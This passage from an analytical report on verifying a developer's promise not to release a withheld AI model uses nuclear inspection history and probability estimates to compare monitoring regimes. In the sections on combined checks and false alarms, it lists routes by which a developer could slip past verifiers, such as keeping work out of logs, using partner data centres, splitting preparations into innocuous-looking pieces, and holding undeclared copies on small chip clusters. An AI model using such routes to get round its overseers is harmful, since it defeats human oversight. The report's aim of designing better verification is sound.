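South Africa built six nuclear weapons and part of a seventh, then dismantled them in 1990 and 1991. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and declared its nuclear material to the IAEA, but did not disclose the weapons until March 1993. Inspectors therefore spent more than a year accounting for highly enriched uranium without being told that it had come from bombs.

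To check that the declaration was complete, the inspectors had to work out how much highly enriched uranium the country had ever made. They used years of operating records from the enrichment plant to compare the uranium that went in with the product and waste that came out. An early calculation left an apparent gap, but after further work they judged that it was within the uncertainty of the old records and measurements.

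After President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the weapons, the inspectors also audited the dismantling records, visited the former weapons buildings and watched workers make two test shafts in the Kalahari desert unusable. The government had destroyed many documents about the weapons' design. The IAEA found no indication that the declaration was incomplete or that the programme had continued. It also accepted a standing invitation to visit any place connected with the programme, so it did not treat the question as permanently settled.

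South Africa was an unusually easy case because the programme had ended and the government wanted inspectors to believe it. A developer that had abandoned a model could similarly help a verifier by providing years of training and serving records to compare with its electricity bills. The comparison might show that the developer had never run the model on a large scale, but it would not rule out a retained copy, because copying two terabytes uses almost no electricity.

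### Iraq: inspectors who found nothing

In late 2002, inspectors returned to Iraq after nearly four years away. The UN Security Council had required Iraq to account fully for its past weapons programmes, so Iraq had to prove that it had given them up. But it had secretly destroyed chemical and biological weapons in 1991 without keeping adequate records, and could no longer prove what it had done. A developer that deleted a model without witnesses would have the same difficulty.

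By 7 March 2003 the IAEA had carried out 218 nuclear inspections at 141 sites in Iraq. Its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that it had found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The inspectors also investigated specific accusations and concluded that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were probably for rockets rather than centrifuges, and that documents about a uranium purchase from Niger were forgeries.

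Nine days later, US Vice President Dick Cheney said ElBaradei was wrong, and the invasion began that week. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and made no concerted effort to restart it.

People can reasonably disagree about what to conclude from inspections that find nothing. Suppose that the 218 inspections in Iraq would have had a 70% chance of finding a revived nuclear programme if one existed. Somebody who initially put the chance of a programme at 50% should have lowered it to about 23%, while somebody who started at 90% should have lowered it only to about 73%. If the second person also thought Iraq was very good at hiding things, the inspections should hardly have changed their estimate.

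An AI company that distrusts a rival could dismiss a clean inspection in the same way. The two companies could reduce this risk by agreeing beforehand which checks inspectors would make, how likely each was to catch a violation, and what result would satisfy them. If no result would satisfy one of the companies, it is better to find out before the inspection.

### Iran: losing access and the record

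Inspectors lost access to Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. Israel began bombing the facilities on 13 June, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month. In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

At the time of the first attack, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this and estimated the rest from operating records. The total would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's current head, said in an interview quoted in Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* that the material could be enough for up to ten bombs, but that this did not mean Iran had one.

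The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) said that the agency aimed to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, so verification was overdue a month after the last checks. It also said that the longer the agency went without access, the greater the risk that it could give no assurance. The agency's confidence had been falling even before the war. Crisis Group quotes an earlier warning from Grossi that Iran's refusal to allow access to monitoring equipment was weakening the agency's continuity of knowledge.

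Iran let inspectors back into some undamaged sites in autumn 2025 under an agreement signed in Cairo, then cancelled the agreement in November. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. By June, the only facility inspectors had recently visited was the Bushehr nuclear power plant, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). The agency could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had, where it was, or whether Iran was making more. Iranian officials had said enrichment had stopped, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, but inspectors could not confirm this.

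Satellites only partly made up for the lost access. In February, the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but the images could not show what the vehicles were carrying. The exact location of one enrichment plant at Isfahan is also unknown. Iran declared the plant the day before the first attack, and inspectors had planned to visit on the day the bombing started.

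In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. On 13 November Grossi reported that the agency still could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material from peaceful use. As of 29 November, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, was refusing inspections of the attacked sites unless the IAEA condemned the strikes (Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (2026)).

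Grossi's statement means that the IAEA doesn't know whether Iran has diverted uranium. A verifier of a withheld model would also need a way to report that it couldn't determine whether there was a violation. If the company had refused access, readers could mistake "we found no violation" for a clean result.

Iran's reasons for refusing inspections show that distrust of a verifier's motives can end them. Military action has twice followed IAEA findings, and Iran accuses its attackers of using the inspectors' authority as a pretext. The Business Times reported that Iran also objected to a US offer of $20 million for information about its nuclear work, saying it might tempt inspectors to spy. The stakes are much lower for an AI developer, but it too might refuse inspections if it thought the findings would reach a competitor or support a lawsuit.

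After a gap in monitoring, inspectors would find it harder to account for a model than for uranium. If they returned to Iran and found all 440.9 kg of uranium, they would know that nobody had turned that material into a bomb. If they found less, they would have to work out whether the bombing had destroyed or buried the rest. But if they lost access to a withheld model for a month and then found its file untouched, they still would not know whether someone had copied it.

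### Capability, intention and the wording of a judgement

To plan its inspections of a country, the IAEA maps the technical routes by which the country could obtain material for a bomb. In this analysis, the IAEA deliberately does not judge whether the government intends to follow any of them. Intelligence agencies have to judge intentions as well, using sources such as intercepted messages and informants.

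A state may be able to start building a weapon without having decided to. In May 2025, the US Defense Intelligence Agency put Iran's breakout time at less than a week, but also judged that Iran was almost certainly not producing nuclear weapons. Iran was therefore very capable of starting but had apparently not decided to. A developer with a nearly finished model is always capable of starting to prepare a release, and its management could decide to do so in one meeting. This is another reason for a verifier to report on activities and say little about intentions.

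Under a 2015 directive, US intelligence agencies making such judgements use "very unlikely" for a probability of 5–20%, "likely" for 55–80% and "almost certain" for 95–99%. Analysts also rate their confidence in a judgement as low, moderate or high, depending on the quality of their sources and reasoning. They must not put the confidence level and the probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. For example, one can be highly confident that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads.

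In a 2007 estimate, US intelligence agencies had high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, but only moderate confidence that it had not restarted the programme by mid-2007. It is easier to establish that work stopped at some point than that nobody has resumed it. A footnote defined the weapons programme as weapon design and secret uranium work, which excluded Iran's declared enrichment. Critics argued that many readers missed the footnote and thought Iran had stopped far more than it had. A verifier who reports that a developer has stopped "preparing" a model for release needs to define that word in the main text.

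A carefully worded judgement can still be wrong. In October 2002, US agencies expressed high confidence that Iraq was continuing its nuclear, chemical and biological programmes. The State Department's intelligence bureau correctly dissented on the nuclear part, saying the evidence did not add up to a compelling case.

A report on a withheld model could use the same system, so that readers know both the estimate and what might change it. It might say, "It is very unlikely that the developer is preparing this model for release. Our confidence is moderate because we examined the deployment tickets and routing tables but not the company's revenue forecasts."

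### Whether AI needs its own IAEA

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for the most advanced AI. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, notes that critics often reject this idea because AI differs from nuclear technology, rules would be hard to enforce, or companies rather than governments do most AI development. Krawec examines 24 of the IAEA's tools individually, without arguing for or against a new agency.

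Krawec rates a public database as the most feasible of the three tools discussed in detail. The IAEA has an internal system that collects news, scientific papers, social media posts and other public material twice a day, and analysts check the entries and correct their labels. Independent researchers could build a public database of this kind for AI without anyone's permission. For a withheld model, it could record partners' remarks, unnamed models on public testing sites, and names that appear in software logs. It would also record how often such signs turned out to be false alarms, which nobody currently tracks well.

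Krawec gives voluntary reporting a medium rating, because companies already publish system cards but would have to agree to disclose more. Mandatory lists of the hardware in each data centre get a low rating, because no international body has the power to demand them. More broadly, Krawec recommends comparing public information, the developer's declarations and inspectors' own findings, as the IAEA does with states. This method would suit a withheld model well, because a developer would struggle to keep all three sources consistent with a false story.

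Much of this field concerns a different problem, which is detecting unauthorised training and unauthorised data centres. An earlier survey, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), described ten methods for doing this. Most of them, such as satellite images, customs records and energy monitoring, are ways to find large collections of chips or the money spent on them. Two could help directly with a withheld model: whistleblowers, and inspections of the developer that include interviews and document audits.

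Andersson Sundén and colleagues favour a new organisation that would monitor continuously and send inspectors when something looked wrong. They want some inspections to start automatically, because governments are often unwilling to accuse a country with a powerful ally. They identify pay as a practical difficulty, since inspectors at the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart earn about $80,000–130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000–3 million. Another difficulty is that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would have to keep revising their methods.

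The best argument for an IAEA for AI is that inspectors could track advanced chips from the factory onwards, much as they track fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in bombs. Only a few companies can make these chips, training a leading model takes many thousands of them, and a chip, unlike a file, can't be in two places at once. A company could still cheat by borrowing chips from a hidden site to fill its racks during a count, just as a state might borrow uranium, but tracking would make a very large secret training run much harder.

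This argument is much weaker for a model that already exists. Chips are more like centrifuges than uranium, because they produce and run a model but are not what it is made of. After bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants in June 2025, inspectors still wanted to know where the uranium was. Similarly, even a perfect register of the world's AI chips would not show where a developer had stored a two-terabyte model file.

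Chip records could help an agency detect a public launch, but it would have to account for compute almost exactly to detect preparations for one. An agency that only counted chips could therefore help enforce a pause in training, but to check on a withheld model it would also need the right to read the developer's records and question its staff.

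## How much confidence a combination of checks can give

No check described so far would reliably catch a developer preparing a withheld model for release, so a verifier would have to use several. Suppose a developer promises on 1 January not to release a stored model, or prepare it for release, for a year. The verifier can read deployment records, review budgets and capacity bookings, and interview staff. The developer might break the promise by secretly finishing the preparations in December, so that it could launch the model as soon as the year ended.

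Every input in the table is an assumption, and nobody has measured these figures at a real company.

| Input | Assumed value | Reason for choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed to prepare the release | 7 days | The developer withheld the model shortly before launch |
| Inspectors' visits | One day in 30 | Close to the IAEA's one-month goal for the most sensitive material |
| Time the verifier needs to respond | 3 days | Enough for a question, an inspection and a decision |
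| Chance that the developer secretly prepares a release during the year | 10% | The prior used earlier for company denials |
| Chance that deployment records fail to reveal it | 50% | Guess |
| Chance that budgets and bookings fail to reveal it | 50% | Guess |
| Chance that interviews fail to reveal it | 80% | Guess |
| Weeks in which innocent work sets off an alarm | 5% | Guess |

### How often a visit falls within the preparation

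If inspectors visit on one day in every 30 and the company can't predict which, a seven-day preparation for release has about a 23% chance (7 in 30) of overlapping with a visit and a 77% chance of being finished without one.

Even the 23% depends on the visits being unpredictable. Suppose the inspectors pick one random day in each 30-day period and come on the tenth. The company then knows that they won't return for the next 20 days. For this reason, Avenhaus and Krieger (2011), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, assume that a nuclear plant's operator would start cheating either at the beginning of the year or right after a visit. The verifier can remove this advantage by drawing lots every morning, with a 1 in 30 chance of a visit that day. The chance of at least one visit during the preparation falls slightly, to 1 − (29/30)⁷, or 21%, but the company can no longer learn anything from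 one visit about the date of the next.

The table uses daily draws. The 50-day row matches the interval between OpenAI's withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra and its launch of GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Length of preparation | Visits on one day in 30 | Visits on one day in 7 | Inspectors present every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3% | 14% | 100% |
| 7 days | 21% | 66% | 100% |
| 14 days | 38% | 88% | 100% |
| 50 days | 82% | Over 99.9% | 100% |

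A visit late in the preparation doesn't help much. If the verifier needs three days to respond, the inspectors have to arrive within the first four days, and the chance of that is only 13% with monthly visits. The cost of checks rises roughly in proportion to their frequency, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, so weekly visits would cost about four times as much as monthly ones.

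Inspectors who are on site every working day will always overlap with a seven-day preparation, though they may not notice it. But if the model is already on production servers and the company can launch it within an hour, it could do so while the inspectors are away, since a 40-hour week covers only 24% of the time. Only an automatic alarm covers nights and weekends.

Nuclear researchers have studied random visits for decades. In *A Model for Randomized Unannounced Inspections at Any Time*, Lu estimated that inspectors who could start a visit at any time might meet the same goals with significantly fewer resources. *A Scheme for Randomized Inspections* adds that random visits can also intrude less on the plant's work.

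Not all of these results apply to a withheld model. In Avenhaus and Krieger's calculation, the operator's gain grows with the time it cheats undetected. An operator that cheats despite two flawless visits a year can expect about four months before the inspectors catch it, or six months if each visit has a 50% chance of missing the cheating. A developer needs only seven days, so two visits a year would almost never give any warning.

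*Random Inspection Planning For Misuse Detection In Safeguards* (Krieger, Bevill and colleagues, 2021) uses a more suitable measure: the chance of detecting misuse while its signs last. Signs of release preparation can outlast the work. If the company keeps its logs for 90 days, random visits averaging one a month have a 95% chance of at least one falling within that time. Inspectors could then find a model that the company had prepared but not yet released, but they would be too late to stop one that it launched as soon as it was ready.

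### What a clean result is worth

Suppose the verifier now has a team at the company every day, so only the quality of the checks matters. If the three checks fail independently, they all miss a real preparation 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 20% of the time. Out of 1,000 developers in this position, 100 prepare a release, and the checks miss 20 of them. If the 900 honest developers all pass, the verifier reports 920 clean results, of which 20 are wrong. A clean result lowers the chance that the developer prepared a release from 10% to about 2.2%.

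This result depends heavily on the assumption that the checks are independent. Inspectors might use the deployment tickets to decide whom to interview and which budget lines to question, in which case all three checks depend on the company's logs. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a team preparing a release keeps its work out of the logs, and that all three checks miss it when that happens. The combined miss rate rises to 30% + 70% × 20% = 44%, and a clean result lowers the probability that a release is being prepared from 10% to only 4.7%.

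Even if more checks of the company's logs caught every preparation recorded there, they would still miss the 30% that don't appear. The chance of a secret preparation after a clean result could therefore not fall below 3.2%. Adding one check that doesn't use the company's logs does better. If a chip supplier's invoices would reveal half of all secret preparations, whether or not they appear in the logs, the miss rate falls from 44% to 22% and the chance of a secret preparation after a clean result falls to 2.4%.

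| Checks | Miss rate | Chance of preparation after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent checks | 20% | 2.2% |
| The same checks, all dependent on company logs | 44% | 4.7% |
| Perfect checks, all dependent on company logs | 30% | 3.2% |
| The three dependent checks plus suppliers' invoices | 22% | 2.4% |

Different kinds of evidence can all come from one source. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the Anthropic report it examined relied substantially on the company's own tests, its own monitoring and a survey of its own staff. A mistake or bias at Anthropic could have affected all three.

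Interviews can be more independent of the logs if the verifier chooses people from the staff directory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests making every employee's visit to the verifier equally long, so that managers can't identify a whistleblower by how long they talked.

Wasil and colleagues compare a combination of methods to slices of Swiss cheese, in which one slice covers the holes in another. The comparison works when several checks cover the same kind of violation, but a developer can also choose a route that fewer checks cover. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that a verification system is only about as strong as its weakest part, because a sensible cheater will choose the route where detection is least likely. Suppose the checks miss 20% of preparations in the developer's own data centres but 90% of those at a partner company. A developer that knows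 this will use the partner, and a clean result will lower a 10% prior probability of preparation only to 9.1%. The verifier should therefore spend its next dollar on checks at the partner, even if it could more easily improve those at the developer's own data centres.

### When honest developers set off alarms

So far we have assumed that honest developers never set off an alarm, which is unrealistic. Staff who use the model will open its files, and safety researchers will load it onto servers. Work on the model's descendants will also set off alarms. For example, if OpenAI reuses GPT-6.1 Astra's base model, as it hoped to, a check for jobs that load that base model will go off repeatedly.

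If innocent work sets off an alarm in 5% of weeks, an honest developer can expect an average of 2.6 false alarms a year and has a 93% chance of at least one, so the verifier would rarely be able to report a year without alarms.

The 900 honest developers among the 1,000 would cause about 2,340 false alarms. The checks would catch 80 of the 100 that were preparing a release, so only about one alarm in 30 would be real. If 1% of developers were preparing a release, about one in 300 would be real.

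A verifier that published every alarm would repeatedly accuse honest companies, some of whose share prices might fall each time. Journalists and regulators would soon learn to ignore its announcements, even when one was correct. The verifier could instead report only very strong signs, but most of those appear late in the preparation, when little time is left.

Cankaya describes the same problem in monitoring data centres. If a verifier treats every technical fault as a deliberate violation, the agreement will quickly collapse. But if a cheater can explain away every anomaly as a fault, detection will not deter cheating. The two sides therefore need to agree beforehand on a procedure for deciding whether an anomaly was accidental or deliberate.

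Avenhaus and Krieger are less concerned about false alarms at nuclear plants, concluding that inspectors can ignore them when planning the dates of their visits. That is probably also true of the dates of visits to an AI developer, but it assumes that somebody resolves each false alarm. Investigating a false alarm even has some value, because it establishes that the operator was not cheating at the time.

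### From a question to a challenge inspection

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists responses to unclear evidence in order of severity. The verifier can ask for an explanation, investigate one site or team closely, use more intrusive methods than usual, or demand that the developer switch off computers during the inquiry. For a withheld model, a workable procedure might be:

1. The verifier sends a private question on the day of the alarm, and the developer has 24 hours to produce the relevant ticket or job file.
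2. If the answer is incomplete, the developer blocks every route between the model and customers' accounts until the question is settled.
3. The verifier makes a challenge inspection, in which it chooses the place and arrives at short notice. Inspectors hash the files they find, read the routing table and question the engineers involved.
4. The verifier publishes its finding. If the developer refuses entry, the verifier publishes that instead, and the agreement counts the refusal as a violation.

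The block in the second step would cost an honest developer little, because the developer has already said that customers won't get the model, while switching off a whole data centre could cost millions. The block becomes expensive only if the promise also covers the model's descendants and the developer is about to launch one.

Nuclear rules are a guide to how little notice a developer should get before an inspection. Switzerland's *Safeguards Ordinance of 4 June 2021 (SaO)* requires nuclear facilities to admit unannounced inspectors within two hours of their arrival. An engineer could delete a routing entry in two hours, so AI inspectors would also need logs that nobody can alter.

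Suppose the written question clears 90% of false alarms and wrongly clears 10% of real ones. Suppose the challenge inspection then clears 95% of the remaining false alarms and another 10% of the real ones.

| Stage | Real alarms left | False alarms left | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alarm | 80 | 2,340 | 3% |
| After the written question | 72 | 234 | 24% |
| After the challenge inspection | 65 | 12 | About 85% |

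A public accusation would now usually be right. But the procedure misses 15 more cheaters, which raises the total miss rate from 20% to 35%. The chance that a developer with a clean result prepared a release rises from 2.2% to about 3.8%. A verifier that wants its accusations to be believed has to accept weaker clean results, unless it can improve the investigation itself.

A patient developer might split release preparation into small pieces and explain each one as research. The verifier should therefore keep a record of the alarms it has cleared and review them together. A compression job, a speed test and a new capacity booking may each have a good explanation, but all three in one month would justify a challenge inspection.

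### Three packages

The table compares packages of checks that a verifier could use now, within months, or only with new infrastructure. Each package includes the previous one. The miss rates are guesses meant for comparison, except for the 44%, which comes from the example in which every check depends on company logs.

| | Available now | Within months | New infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks | Public statements and embedded evaluators | A deposited hash, access logs and questions about release plans | Network taps, attested chips and split keys |
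| Would catch | Contradictions in public, and work that evaluators happen to see | Use of the registered file, and a launch that goes through normal company systems | The model running on monitored chips despite false logs, and attempts to open a locked copy |
| Would miss | Work outside the evaluators' assignments | Work kept out of the logs, and unregistered copies | Undeclared copies on undeclared chips, and rehearsals disguised as staff use |
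| Cost to the developer's secrets | Moderate, because evaluators see much of the company | Very low for the hash, higher for release plans | Little data leaves, but outsiders' equipment sits close to the weights |
| Time left to respond to a seven-day preparation | Often none | Up to six days, or hours if the first clear sign is a routing entry | Most of the week on monitored chips, and no deadline for a copy that stays locked |
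| Assumed miss rate | 70% | 44% | 11% |
| Chance of preparation after a clean result | 7.2% | 4.7% | 1.2% |

The first package does poorly because no evaluator's assignment covers release preparation. An evaluator that learned of such preparation anyway would have to publish in time. Reuters reported that companies and evaluators argue over redactions because information a company regards as valuable intellectual property can also matter for judging risk. The day before Anthropic announced its arrangement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews and timely publication, and that evaluators disclose any limits on their access.

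Developers could add the second package without inventing anything. A commenter on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* suggested a small login tool that would show METR whenever a company changed who could use a model, using codenames for the models and staff. For a withheld model, a sudden grant of access to the customer-serving team would stand out within minutes. Answering questions about release plans would require the developer to reveal more, and those plans would be valuable to a rival, so an evaluator should ask the questions and publish only the conclusion.

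A clean result from the second package should also have an expiry date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and proposes that findings lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. If a release takes seven days to prepare, a clean result more than a week old gives no assurance that the model isn't ready now. The paper also recommends combining occasional deep reviews with continuous automatic monitoring and extra reviews after major events. Here, the developer's withholding announcement would trigger the first review, and any new flagship launch another.

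The best current audits reach only the first of the four AI Assurance Levels. The paper that proposes these levels recommends the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies and judges the top two not yet feasible, including the one at which auditors could rule out serious deception.

The 11% for the third package is 44% × 25%, which assumes that the hardware evidence misses a quarter of preparations and doesn't depend on the company's logs. Cankaya wants such a system to cost less than 10% as much as the computers it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install. In 2026 Amodo Design was still building a pilot on a single rack, so nobody knows whether a full-sized system would meet those targets. Scher and Thiergart note that more physical access can often substitute for missing technology. For instance, a developer could let inspectors stand beside the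 machines that hold the model until the taps are ready.

Even the third package leaves one route weakly covered. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a very strict treaty that combines chip monitoring with challenge inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. They acknowledge that this much verification could leak sensitive information. Their treaty would still allow groups of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, enough to hold one copy of a trillion-weight model at one byte per weight. A developer could use them to compress and test an undeclared copy, but would need far more chips to serve the model to the public.

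For a verifier that can't wait for new hardware, suppliers' records are probably the best addition to the second package. In the example, checking invoices that would reveal half of all secret preparations lowers the chance of secret preparation after a clean result from 4.7% to 2.4%, about two-thirds of the improvement from the third package. The developer would only need to let its chip suppliers and cloud providers answer the verifier's questions directly.
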